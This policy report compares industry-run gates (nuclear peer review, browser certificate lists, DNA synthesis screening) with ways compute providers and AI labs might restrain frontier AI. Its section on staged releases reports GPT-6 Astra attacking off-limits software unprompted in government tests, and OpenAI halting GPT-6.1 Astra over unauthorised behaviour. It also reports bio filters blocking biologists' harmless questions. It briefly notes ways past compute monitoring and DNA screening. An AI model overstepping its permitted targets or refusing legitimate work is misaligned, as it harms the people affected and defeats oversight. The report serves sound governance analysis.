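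The new operators may join INPO once they need insurance. But the NRC is planning fewer inspections, which its chair, Ho Nieh, has justified partly by the industry's strong safety culture. He considers INPO's inspections far more intrusive than his agency's. If the NRC inspects less because INPO's peer review is good, and new operators then stay out of that review, they could get weaker oversight from both the government and the industry.

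### Web browsers and certificates

When a browser opens a secure website, it checks the site's certificate, a small file in which a certificate authority (here called an issuer) vouches for the site's identity. Each browser comes with a list of trusted issuers. An issuer that isn't on Chrome's list can still sell certificates, but Chrome users would see a full-page warning instead of the customer's website.

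Issuers and browser makers write common rules in a body called the CA/Browser Forum. The Forum doesn't remove anyone. As DigiCert, a large issuer, explains, each browser maker decides for itself, after a public discussion that anybody can read. Google's removal of the issuer Entrust in 2024 shows the usual steps:

1. **Disclosure.** The issuer reports its mistakes in public and promises to fix them.
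2. **Judgement.** The browser maker looks at the record. Google found six years of broken rules, promises that Entrust hadn't kept and too little progress.
3. **A date.** Google announced its decision on 27 June and set a deadline of 31 October, which it later moved to 11 November.
4. **A slow exit.** Entrust certificates from before the deadline kept working until they expired. Chrome rejected newer ones.
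5. **Replacement.** Website owners bought their next certificate from somebody else.

Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) explains the decision and the timetable. Apple and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, set their own deadlines later in November, according to DigiCert. In *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement* (2024), Entrust blamed a misreading of the Forum's rules and said that its attempt to correct the problem had caused further errors that didn't affect security. That may be true, but Google's complaint was mainly about how Entrust had responded to its errors over the years, so how serious each one was mattered less.

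Google had already acted against a bigger issuer, Symantec, then one of the largest. In 2017 it announced that Chrome would stop trusting Symantec's certificates after years of improperly issued certificates. Symantec sold its certificate business to DigiCert that year, and by late 2018 Chrome was rejecting all certificates from the old system. In 2011, browser makers removed the Dutch issuer DigiNotar after hackers used it to create false certificates, and it went bankrupt within weeks.

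Browser makers can be strict because the consequences fall mainly on others. The issuer loses its customers, and website owners have to switch to another issuer, but many are eager to sell to them. DigiCert, for example, put up a page advertising its services to Entrust's customers. Because the issuer is phased out slowly, hardly any websites suddenly stop working. Google doesn't depend on fees from the issuers it judges, whereas SpaceX would lose Anthropic's rent if it refused to supply Anthropic. The main risk for Google is that users irritated by the warnings switch to a browser without them, and that risk shrinks when Apple and Mozilla also stop trusting the issuer.

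Browser makers police certificate sellers, so this isn't an industry policing itself. The separation is imperfect, because Google also issues certificates and could gain from a competitor's removal. The public record helps guard against abuse, since outsiders can check whether the issuer really broke the rules. No government has to approve a removal. Nobody has a good count of the attacks the system has prevented, but browser makers have shown that they will refuse a large company's certificates and keep refusing them.

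### DNA made to order

Laboratories can order DNA online by sending a company the sequence they want. In 2006 a *Guardian* reporter ordered a fragment of smallpox DNA this way and had it delivered to a London address. In 2009 five companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) and agreed to screen every order and customer. If a sequence resembles part of a dangerous pathogen or toxin, the company finds out who wants it and why before deciding whether to make it.

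The gene synthesis consortium's five founders had about 80% of the world's capacity, according to ATUM's *World’s Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*. The consortium had grown to 23 members by 2022, but the usual estimate of its share is still 80%. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit, concludes that about one order in five probably goes unscreened. This is a rough guess, because some non-members may screen their orders and market share isn't the same as share of orders. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) says only that members have most of the capacity.

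The share of companies that screen is probably lower than their share of the market, since the biggest suppliers joined first. The funder Sentinel Bio aims to have more than 80% of companies screening both orders and customers by 2030 (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). Even if it meets that goal, someone looking for a careless supplier would need to find only one. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* estimates that about 34% of suppliers are in China, beyond the reach of American rules.

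Consortium members have a weak incentive to be strict. Screening costs money, delays orders and sometimes turns away a paying customer, who may go to a competitor that doesn't screen. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Jason Gammack, who runs a synthesis company, calls the consortium useful but "largely an honor system". A company has to show that it can screen before it joins, but the consortium doesn't require another test afterwards, according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022).

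In the best-known independent test, Kevin Esvelt and two colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. Screening therefore has weaknesses beyond the unscreened fifth of the market. Gammack expects AI to make screening harder still, because AI can redesign a dangerous sequence so that it no longer resembles anything in the databases.

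Unusually, the companies have asked the government to regulate them. A law would impose the same costs on competitors that don't screen. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that in June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and other signatories asked Congress for one. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, lists this industry support as one reason screening has gained political momentum, but warns that the industry could capture its regulator.

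American policy on DNA screening has moved back and forth. ChinaTalk reports that in 2025 the Trump administration dropped a Biden-era screening framework and promised a stronger replacement. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) nevertheless describes a federal standard due to tighten on 13 October 2026, when companies would have to catch sequences based on what they do as well as what they look like. Eleven days before the deadline, the government still hadn't published the guidance it had promised. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and some companies may have been unsure which rules applied.

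The replacement came on 5 November. Researchers with federal funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the desktop machines that make it, from government-approved suppliers, which must verify their customers and screen orders. The rules take effect in stages over 340 days, according to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of reporting in *Science*.

The policy gives the gate government backing for the first time, but only for some customers, because privately funded researchers can still buy from anyone. It also doesn't cover sequences shorter than 50 base pairs (the units of DNA), and Esvelt points out that someone could order many short pieces from different companies and join them together. It covers new desktop machines but not those already in laboratories. The agency responsible for checking suppliers may not have enough money to do it.

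NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress could extend the system to all customers. A bipartisan bill, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, would require every supplier to screen, and a California bill would do much the same within the state.

### Seven gates compared

The last column of this table is again a judgement. For gates that still work, the count starts at the first good evidence that a refusal mattered: 2008 for shops that sold games, 1988 for INPO (the firings over Peach Bottom), and 2011 for browsers (DigiNotar).

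| Gate | Share of supply | Detection | Cost of a refusal | Gatekeeper's incentive | State support | Years of real force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents Company | Nearly all raw film, at first | Poor in cinemas | No good film stock, until France supplied some | Shut out rivals, but cost Eastman sales | Courts enforced its patents, then broke it up | about 2 |
| Production Code | About 95% of American films | Staff read scripts and watched films | No first-run cinemas | Avoid boycotts and censors | Threat of censorship | about 19 |
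| Comics Code | Most newsstand comics, but not Dell's | Staff read comics before printing | Wholesalers sent comics back | Avoid protests | Threat of a law | about 25 |
| Game ratings | Nearly all console games | Undercover shoppers; weak on hidden content | No consoles or big shops | Refusing costs little | Threat of a law, mostly until 2011 | about 18 so far |
| INPO | All nuclear utilities, few start-ups | Regular inspections by peers | Insurance, and possibly the plant | One accident hurts everyone | Strong federal regulator | about 38 so far |
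| Browser lists | All the main browsers | Public incident reports | Nearly all customers | Refusing costs almost nothing | None needed | about 15 so far |
| DNA screening | Perhaps 80% of the market | No retest after joining | Customer tries another supplier | Refusing loses a sale | Little until November 2026 | 17, but never complete |

The industry-run gates that lasted have a hold on every route to the customer. A console maker has one because it designed the machine. INPO has one because nobody can legally run a commercial reactor without a licence, and few would try it without insurance. Good detection wasn't enough for the film and comics offices, which read almost everything in advance but lost control because, in the end, they didn't have a hold on every route.

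Government support helps, but browser makers have managed without it because they don't need the certificate issuers' money and plenty of other issuers can serve the customers. By contrast, a DNA company that refuses an order loses the sale and can't stop a competitor from taking it. AI labs that agreed to delay their own models would be more like the DNA companies. They would share some of the nuclear operators' fear of a disaster that hurts the whole industry, but they would lack the regional monopolies that made it easier for utilities to act on that fear.

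Seven cases can't establish any of this firmly. They are well-known examples, not a random sample of the gates that industries have tried, and schemes that collapse within a few months leave fewer records and attract fewer historians. Rosenbacke and colleagues' larger collection, which covers fifty older ways of controlling people and institutions, has a similar problem. They found that almost every one began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the others. That is encouraging for a lab that wants to go first, but it doesn't show how many such rules led nowhere.

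Failures are easy to find. The commission that admired INPO also described a voluntary programme, begun in 2004, under which big American investment banks assessed their own risks. The head of the agency in charge called it fundamentally flawed and ended it in 2008, during the financial crisis. Electric utilities persuaded the government to rely on a voluntary plan for storing coal ash, and in 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and spilled more than a billion gallons of the ash.

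A gate can also last without reducing harm. The FTC measured whether children could buy violent games, not whether the games would have hurt them. American reactors might have become safer under the NRC alone. No attack with synthetic DNA is known, which may mean that screening works or that very few people have tried.

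## Could the suppliers of computing power enforce the rules?

A compute provider could stop a lab that rents its chips from finishing a large training run, but most providers would lose money by doing so. Google, Meta and xAI would be harder to stop because they train mainly on chips they or their parent companies own.

### Who holds the chips?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It estimates that Google owned the most, mainly because of the TPU chips Google designs for itself.

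Those figures cover all the chips each company owns, not just those it rents out. The big owners also use their chips to train their own models and run products such as search and advertising, and it is unclear which use is largest, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are almost certainly the top three AI clouds, while Meta has no cloud business.

There are also few firms further up the supply chain. Epoch AI's ownership data covers chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and China's Huawei. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists TSMC, Intel, Samsung and China's SMIC among the handful of companies that manufacture cutting-edge chips.

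Whether suppliers could enforce a compute gate depends mainly on whose chips each lab uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute the five biggest developers were using in December 2025, in Nvidia H100 equivalents.

| Lab | Median estimate (90% range), millions of H100s | Main owners of the chips | Outsiders who could refuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25 to 2.19) | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave | All three |
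| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01 to 2.55) | Google | SpaceX, for capacity that Google has since rented |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84 to 1.72) | Amazon, Google | Both, and now SpaceX |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61 to 1.64) | Meta | Google and CoreWeave, for the part Meta rents |
| xAI | 0.62 (0.55 to 0.70) | xAI, now part of SpaceX | Nobody, for most of it |

By the median estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic were using 48% of the five labs' compute. Even if every outside provider followed the same rules, those providers would have firm control over only about half of that compute.

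Cutting off a developer's computing power would require companies outside the existing industry groups. Microsoft could cut off OpenAI, but OpenAI would still have chips at Oracle and CoreWeave, and neither belongs to the Frontier Model Forum or to the three companies planning SAFA.

### From customer check to suspension

The proposal to use compute providers in this way comes largely from Heim and colleagues, who compared them to banks and airlines. Both already check their customers and turn some away on the government's behalf. Their scheme can be set out in five steps:

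1. The provider finds out who the customer is. Cloud companies already hold names, bank details and internet addresses, though customers can fake much of this. Very few customers want enough chips for a frontier model, so the provider could afford the deeper checks that banks make on risky clients, including who ultimately owns the company.
2. It meters what the customer uses. The number of chips multiplied by the hours of use gives an upper limit on the size of any training run. Providers keep these records for billing, and customers can hardly falsify them.
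3. It flags likely training runs. The signs are tens of thousands of chips working together at a steady rate, regular patterns of traffic between them, and little traffic to the internet. The provider can also ask customers what they are doing and check whether the data fits.
4. It asks for proof of compliance before a run passes an agreed size. Under a law, this could be evidence that the lab had notified the government. An industry scheme might ask for an auditor's certificate.
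5. If no proof arrives, it suspends service. It might first slow the job or withdraw some of the chips, and close the account only as a last resort.

Steps 1, 2 and 5 mostly use tools that providers have today. Step 3 is less reliable. In one experiment that Heim and colleagues cite, software learned to tell ten kinds of AI model apart with 95% accuracy, using technical data from more than 3,000 jobs. But a provider that checked 200 large jobs a month with that accuracy would get about ten wrong, and might report an innocent customer each time. Researchers had run most of the test jobs themselves, so real customers' jobs would probably be harder to classify, especially if the customers were trying to hide something.

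This hardly matters for the best-known labs, because Microsoft can tell that OpenAI is training a model without special software. The difficulty with these labs is the fourth step, because the provider can't check for itself whether the lab has run its safety tests.

Confidential computing might eventually let labs prove what they ran without giving away secrets. A chip runs a program in a sealed-off area and produces a signed record of what it ran. Ansari found that cloud companies already have much of the hardware, but none of the four big AI services he studied offered such proof to customers who use their models. He thought it could be ready in two to three years.

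### How big is a training run?

Suppose the rule covers training runs of more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the level at which a US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required labs to report. A chip that can do 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, roughly an H100, spends part of its time waiting for data. If it achieves 40% of its maximum, 100,000 of them do

100,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 = 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second.

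Dividing 10<sup>26</sup> by that gives 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The table varies the number of chips and the size of the run.

| Training run | Chips | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>26</sup> operations | 100,000 | 29 days |
| 10<sup>26</sup> operations | 10,000 | 289 days |
| 10<sup>26</sup> operations | 325,000, as in SpaceX's lease to Anthropic | 9 days |
| A 27th of 10<sup>26</sup> operations | 3,700 | 29 days |

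The company hosting 100,000 chips would find it very hard to miss such a run. But it would have to act quickly, because at the speed in the third row, a lab given 90 days' notice by SpaceX could complete the run ten times before it had to leave. (Newer chips are faster than an H100, so the real number would probably be higher.) A compute gate therefore needs contracts that let the provider suspend a job at once, not just end the lease.

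A lab could also split a run between providers. If it rented 50,000 chips from each of two companies, each would see only half the run. Heim and colleagues compare this to criminals who split a large payment into small ones so that their bank won't report it, and recommend that providers standardise and combine their records. In a voluntary scheme, that would require competing cloud companies to show each other how much their best customers buy.

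The world has plenty of chips for a run this size. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Combined with the estimate in the first table, that implies a world total of about 12 to 17 million H100s. The 29% held outside the five largest owners would be at least 3.4 million. Most of those chips are busy and scattered among many owners, so nobody could simply collect them, but a lab that every big cloud had refused would need less than 3% of them.

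The last row of the table shows how a fixed limit becomes less effective over time. Ansari cites research suggesting that the training compute needed for a given capability falls by about a factor of three each year on the most demanding benchmarks. At that rate, a model that needed 10<sup>26</sup> operations would need a 27th as many after three years, and a lab could train it in a month on 3,700 chips. Lowering the limit would cover that training run, but it would also cover a growing number of ordinary customers.

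Running a finished model takes far less computation than training it. As a rule of thumb, a model does about two operations per parameter (one of its trained numbers) for each token, or piece of a word, that it writes. A model with 100 billion parameters could therefore write about 500 billion answers of 1,000 tokens each with the computation in our training run. A small group misusing a stolen copy could easily go unnoticed, but a company serving the public needs too much computation to hide. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI, with around a billion users, used about half of its compute in 2025 to run models. Providers could therefore still threaten a lab's income after training.

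Research is even harder to police. Scher reports that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s to develop about half of the new techniques used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He knows of no way to find every cluster that small. Testing whether an idea still works in a big model often takes many more chips, so a compute gate might slow the use of new ideas more than their discovery.

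### What can the industry do without an outside certifier?

Ansari's study covers models in use, not training, but it bears on what suppliers can do without a regulator. He rated twenty controls, such as customer checks, usage limits and filters on what a model writes. Fifteen are already available in commercial products because companies need them for billing or to prevent abuse. He then asked how useful each control would be in four settings, two of which matter here.

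| Role of the control | Labs and clouds making voluntary commitments | Cloud platforms setting conditions for access |
|---|---|---|
| Main means of control | 1 | 10 |
| Supporting role | 12 | 6 |
| No useful role | 4 | 4 |
| Blocked by the setting itself | 3 | 0 |

Under voluntary commitments, the only central control is letting others read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The three blocked controls all produce technical evidence of what a computer ran, such as a signed certificate. Someone independent has to vouch for that evidence, but here the companies being inspected are the only ones setting the standards. Ansari accepts that independent auditors or accredited laboratories could change the result, which is a good argument for SAFA if it ends up approving auditors.

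Cloud platforms can enforce rules more effectively because they run the machines. They can measure every request, limit or filter it, and close the customer's account, even if the lab that made the model objects. Google already uses some of this power over Anthropic's models. It scans images that customers send to them through its cloud for suspected child abuse. For certain models, including Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, it also keeps prompts and answers for 60 days, regardless of Anthropic's own data retention policy.

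So suppliers will set conditions on a competitor's product. But Google is checking the people who use Anthropic's models, which helps Anthropic too. Refusing to supply chips for Anthropic's next model would be much more hostile, and Google would lose a large customer.

The ratings also need some caution, because one researcher made them and nobody independently repeated the comparison of settings. His cloud setting assumes that governments are putting some pressure on the platforms. None of the twenty controls adequately restrains a state that runs models on its own machines.

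### Would a supplier turn away a customer?

Banks check their customers partly because the law punishes them if they don't. A cloud company in a voluntary scheme would face no such legal penalty. If it let a forbidden training run continue, it would keep the customer's fees while everyone shared the risk.

Nvidia, the leading chip designer, sells to nearly every company competing in AI. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia's four or five largest customers provided about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026, or 10 to 12.5% each on average, so refusing one of them would put a lot of money at risk. Refusing sales would also be a clumsy way to stop OpenAI, which rents most of its compute. Nvidia would have to refuse Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, or persuade all three to keep its chips away from OpenAI, one of their most important customers.

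Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, doesn't sound eager to enforce the rules. At a conference in Los Angeles on 14 September, he called recent predictions of disaster "irresponsible" and said the idea of AI destroying humanity had no basis in science, The Straits Times reports. He was responding to the warnings, not to a proposal to withhold chips. But he also opposed the draft order for a public-private regulator, and he seems unlikely to give up a tenth of Nvidia's data-centre sales over a danger he considers unscientific.

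The big clouds have a different conflict of interest, because they have invested in the labs they would police. Microsoft has a stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have stakes in Anthropic. A cloud company that suspended its own lab would lose rent and also reduce the value of its shares. Suspending a competitor of that lab might increase their value. The likely result is a gate that is lenient with partners and strict with everyone else, and a joint refusal would raise questions under competition law as well. (American and British regulators were already examining these partnerships when Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024.)

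An investor does have one good reason to be strict, which is that it could lose its whole investment if the lab causes a disaster. Amazon might well press Anthropic to be careful for that reason, but it would probably do so privately, long before it considered cutting off Anthropic's computing power.

Long contracts make it even harder for suppliers to refuse service. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI. If all its suppliers suspended service for a month and OpenAI stopped paying, they would together lose about $4 billion. Some may have borrowed against their data centres, and lenders expect payments to continue. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that this financing depends on rapid progress and will keep the labs from slowing down.

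A provider may also have no right to suspend a customer for breaking an industry rule that didn't exist when the customer signed. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could add safety conditions to their terms of service and enforce them without waiting for a law. For big customers with negotiated contracts, those conditions would mostly have to wait for new agreements, and some current ones run for years.

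Newer cloud companies such as CoreWeave need large customers to fill their expensive data centres, as do firms like SpaceX that have begun renting out data centres they built for themselves. A lab that Microsoft had refused would be an attractive customer. Microsoft also rents chips from newer clouds and then rents them out again. In those cases the company running the data centre may not know whose model is on its machines, so a rule would have to bind both that company and the one renting out its chips.

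### Other chips

When the Motion Picture Patents Company cut off its competitors' supply of Eastman film, the competitors needed about eight months to find a steady source in France. A lab that Nvidia refused to supply would have less trouble, because alternatives to Nvidia's chips are already in use. Anthropic gets most of its computing power from Amazon and Google, which both design their own chips. Anthropic was also planning to buy a large number of Google's TPUs in 2026, so it would own some of its hardware.

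This puts Nvidia in roughly the position Eastman had reached by 1911. If it refused to supply a large lab, it would lose sales to Google and Amazon and might not stop the lab from training. The refusal would still delay the lab, because its engineers would have to adapt their software and Google may not have enough chips to spare.

Google and Amazon still depend on other companies to make their chips, so a manufacturer like TSMC is harder to get around than any one chip designer. But a manufacturer can only withhold future chips, and some labs already have the equivalent of well over a million H100s each.

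China has a separate supply of AI chips. American export limits keep the best chips from Chinese buyers, who use Huawei's Ascend chips and weaker Nvidia and AMD chips designed to comply with the limits. Epoch AI notes that Chinese companies can also rent computing power abroad, and its estimates exclude smuggled chips.

Export limits make work harder for Chinese labs, which gives American suppliers some influence over any lab that rents computing power from them overseas. The limits also give Chinese buyers a strong reason to support Huawei. If American companies added safety conditions, a lab such as DeepSeek would have another reason to switch to Huawei, and American suppliers would then have even less influence over it. Heim and colleagues concluded that even a scheme backed by law would need other countries to join, or developers would move to places with weaker oversight.

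### Does a shortage help?

The best argument for having compute suppliers enforce the rules is that a lab they cut off can't easily get computing power elsewhere. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* points out that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas the goods that nuclear exporters control each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Advanced chips were also scarce when the paper appeared in 2024, and it proposed that governments use access to them as leverage.

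Electricity adds to the pressure. OpenAI's data centres drew about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes, and according to the same 2024 paper, the largest training run of 2030 could need 5 gigawatts. A lab that lost a site of that size couldn't quickly power its chips elsewhere.

A shortage of computing power also makes it cheaper for a supplier to refuse a customer, because others are waiting. If SpaceX cut off Anthropic, it would lose Anthropic's $1.25 billion a month, and its income over the next year would depend on how soon it found a new tenant and how much that tenant paid.

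| Market (invented cases) | Months empty | New rent | Change in income over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortage | 1 | 20% higher | $1.5 billion more |
| Balanced | 2 | The same | $2.5 billion less |
| Glut | 6 | 30% lower | $9.75 billion less |

When computing power is scarce, SpaceX could be as strict as the browser makers, because it could sell the refused customer's capacity to someone else. In a glut, it would be more likely to lose the sale, like a DNA company that turns away an order. A supplier could therefore enforce the same rule strictly one year and leniently the next.

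Epoch AI's figures suggest that the shortage could worsen before it eases. The leading labs together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute has been growing faster than the world total. Within a few years the top labs may hold a much larger share, and their compute could then grow only about as fast as factories make new chips. A lab refused by its provider would find very little spare capacity elsewhere.

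But a supplier can also use this power for purposes other than enforcing the rules. In the shortage row, SpaceX makes money by evicting its tenant, so a safety complaint could be an excuse to raise the rent. Scarcity also encourages labs to buy their own chips, which Anthropic and OpenAI have reportedly both considered. Once they own their data centres, they can run their models there, as Google does now.

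Suppliers would be less reluctant to enforce the rules if each lease required a suspended lab to keep paying. The provider would then lose no rent by suspending a lab, and the lab would have a strong reason to settle the matter quickly. An independent auditor would have to decide when a suspension was justified, or providers could abuse the clause. Labs would hate the clause, but they might have to accept it if computing power were scarce. OpenAI and Anthropic could fairly object that they would be paying for idle chips while Google, Meta and xAI kept training on their own.

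## Can labs hold a model back when others release theirs?

A lab can hold back a finished model for a few months, as Anthropic did in 2026. It can't keep the model's abilities scarce for much longer, because another developer soon releases a comparable model, sometimes one that anyone can download. Whether the delay does any good depends mostly on how people use those months.

### How does a staged release work?

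In a staged release, a lab gives a model to selected users first and widens access later. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early text generator. It first held back the full version, then released the model in steps before the year ended, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. OpenAI finished by publishing the weights, so it couldn't reverse the release. Labs that stage a release today usually keep the weights on machines they control, and change who may use the model and for what.

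A lab first gives access to users it can check individually. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit security holes in software, to around forty companies. Firms like these are easy to vet because they have a legal identity and a reputation to lose. As access widens, the lab has to rely on checks that take less work, such as confirming a customer's identity and employer. It can also set tiers of permitted use, for example by letting security companies, but not ordinary subscribers, ask the model to attack a test system.

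Labs enforce the tiers with filters, usually classifiers, which are smaller programs that check what users ask and what the model writes for signs of misuse. Anthropic says it updates its classifiers based on how people use its models. If a filter flags something suspicious, the lab can block the answer, and it can suspend a customer who keeps trying.

Labs can also filter requests without telling the user. Fortune (2026) reports that when Anthropic released Fable 5, its first Mythos-class model for the general public, it quietly downgraded certain requests, then changed the practice after a backlash. Secrecy makes a filter harder for attackers to probe. But customers who can't tell a refusal from a poor answer can't complain about a mistake, and outsiders can't measure how often the filter is wrong.

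Vetted users can themselves be a weak point. According to Tech Trenches, an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to get into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. Anthropic could at least close that route, because the group had reached the model without needing a copy of its weights.

### What did the labs hold back in 2026?

According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Dario Amodei wrote on X on 21 October that Anthropic first had its Mythos-class models in February, announced Mythos Preview in April and made the first of these models generally available in June. The public therefore didn't know about the models for the first two months. Amodei said the company had waited for stronger safeguards against hacking and had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

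During the restricted period, Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to look for vulnerabilities in important software. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) says the partners found more than 10,000. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, and the US government forced it offline days later. The Next Web sees a paradox in the company withholding its most powerful model, calling for an industry slowdown and then releasing the model anyway. Withholding the model and later releasing it are compatible if the safeguards improved in between, although Anthropic itself judged whether they had.

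OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities instead of holding back the whole model. *Path to Astra* (2026) names it as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking in OpenAI's own safety framework. OpenAI began rolling Astra out to selected organisations on 3 September and planned to open it to paying ChatGPT users over the following days. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Axios reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers gets the full abilities. OpenAI probably loses much less revenue this way than it would by delaying the release, since most customers don't want the model for hacking.

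OpenAI's next model was harder to release in stages. On 28 September the company halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns. It said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Vetting customers helps prevent harmful requests, but it helps much less when the model does things nobody asked for, because an honest customer can lose control of it too.

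On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would delay training and hold back some releases. The training delay, from November to January, was meant to make the next model's weights harder to steal and to improve its alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people intend). It could last longer if the company isn't satisfied by January. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, adds that dozens of technical staff had already moved to safety and security work and more than 100 others were following, including several senior leaders.

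Smaller research projects continue during the delay, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. The article also says the hold on releases covers only some frontier models, until Anthropic gets better at detecting misuse. Scripps News describes a broader hold. The narrower description seems more likely because, according to Tech Trenches, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

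Amodei argues that six weeks is a substantial delay because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* also reports METR's estimate that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. If so, a six-week delay now gives up roughly as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have then.

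Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, but Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day because MSCI, which compiles share indexes, was adding it. So the rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay, though they didn't seem to think it was a disaster.

### Did anyone else wait?

Google kept releasing models. On 18 November, *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced a model that Google describes as having frontier-level intelligence at a lower cost. It was the fourth Gemini 4 model in roughly seven weeks, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*. Google says Neon ranks third on a widely used index of model performance. Customers tired of waiting for Anthropic's next model could therefore use Neon instead.

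A lab that holds a model back alone can lose out without preventing what it feared, as Anthropic did in 2022. It finished training the first Claude that summer and decided not to release it, partly to avoid starting a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT some three months later, and the race began anyway. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* says waiting probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei told the magazine that he suspected the decision was right, but that it was "not totally clear-cut".

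Google did, however, plan to give a version of Neon built for cybersecurity only to trusted defenders, through what it calls the Fairwind Program. All three leading American labs thus limited their models' strongest hacking abilities to vetted users at some point in 2026, without any public agreement. Such a limit is easier to sustain than a delay to a whole model, because the lab can keep selling everything else.

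It also gives some support to Amodei's idea of a "race to the top", in which one lab's good practice pushes others to copy it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He claims those companies then become much more interested in the practice. But Google and OpenAI may simply have feared being blamed for a major hack. Amodei also admits that the strategy works best for a lab at the front, but that being there speeds up the whole field.

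Stricter safeguards can reduce a lab's sales as well as slow it down. Constantin reports Amodei as saying that Anthropic's protections against biological misuse are so strict that biologists joke about them, and that competitors sometimes use this in their sales pitches. Such a pitch may persuade biologists whose harmless questions keep getting blocked.

### What can outsiders check?

Outsiders can usually check what a lab has released and what its product refuses to do. But to measure restraint, they would need to know what the lab would have done otherwise, and they can rarely check that.

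| Claim | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic kept Mythos-class models off general sale until June | Yes from April; before that, only Anthropic knew it had them |
| Waiting cost Anthropic much of its lead | No, since nobody can see what it would have sold |
| The public GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced hacking requests | Yes, by trying |
| GPT-6.1 Astra was not safe enough to release | No, unless OpenAI lets someone test it |
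| Anthropic moved its training run to January | Not the dates, though its prospectus mentioned a delay |
| Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model to develop the next | Only someone inside could |
| Google kept releasing Gemini 4 models | Yes |

The 14-day wait is an experiment that Anthropic announced along with the training delay. For two weeks after it trains a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model to make future models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself draws the line between exempt and restricted work, and that the essay mentions no log and no check on the 14 days. The line is hard to draw because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it a better researcher.

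Government testers can sometimes confirm that a danger exists. Before Astra's release, the UK AI Security Institute tested it in a simulation with OpenAI's hacking filters switched off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra attacked software that other programs depend on, although nobody had asked it to and the targets were off limits. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3% of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). These results are better evidence for OpenAI's caution than the company's own word, but they don't show how well the filters work when switched on.

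Embedded evaluators could check more of the table. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs at thezvi, calls the commitment excellent but thinks the labs haven't given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, because they have intellectual property to protect. According to Tech Trenches, METR spent August to October inside Anthropic, which then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. An evaluator who can see the evidence but not publish it can still reassure the public if the public trusts the evaluator.

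Anthropic's costly six-week delay hasn't satisfied its critics, because they object to the years of work before it. Days before the company's shares began trading, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe lab, and more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the first day of trading. Nolan reports that some safety researchers think the company has pushed the industry closer to AI that builds its own successors.

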